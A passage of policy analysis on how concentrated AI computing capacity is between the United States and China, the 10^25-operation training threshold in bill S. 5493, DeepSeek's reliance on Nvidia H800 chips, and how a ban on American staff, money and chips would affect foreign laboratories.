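Computing capacity is more concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States held about 75 per cent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in their data, and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and Chinese owners may be especially secretive about their systems. New sites such as Stargate UAE will move some capacity abroad.

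Even a small share of world capacity is enough for a large training run. The 25,000 chips in the earlier Abu Dhabi laboratory example could complete 10^25 operations, the threshold in S. 5493, in under 12 days. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

Those chips were American, though. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that both V3 and DeepSeek's later R1 relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed so that it could be sold to China under earlier export controls. Huawei and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but far fewer than Nvidia does.

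If foreign laboratories lost American staff, money and new chips all at once, the loss of staff would probably hurt them first. A British laboratory that relied on American researchers could lose them within months, while its existing chips would stay competitive until rivals moved to newer ones. If the ban also stopped American companies from training larger models, the only rivals with better hardware might be in China.
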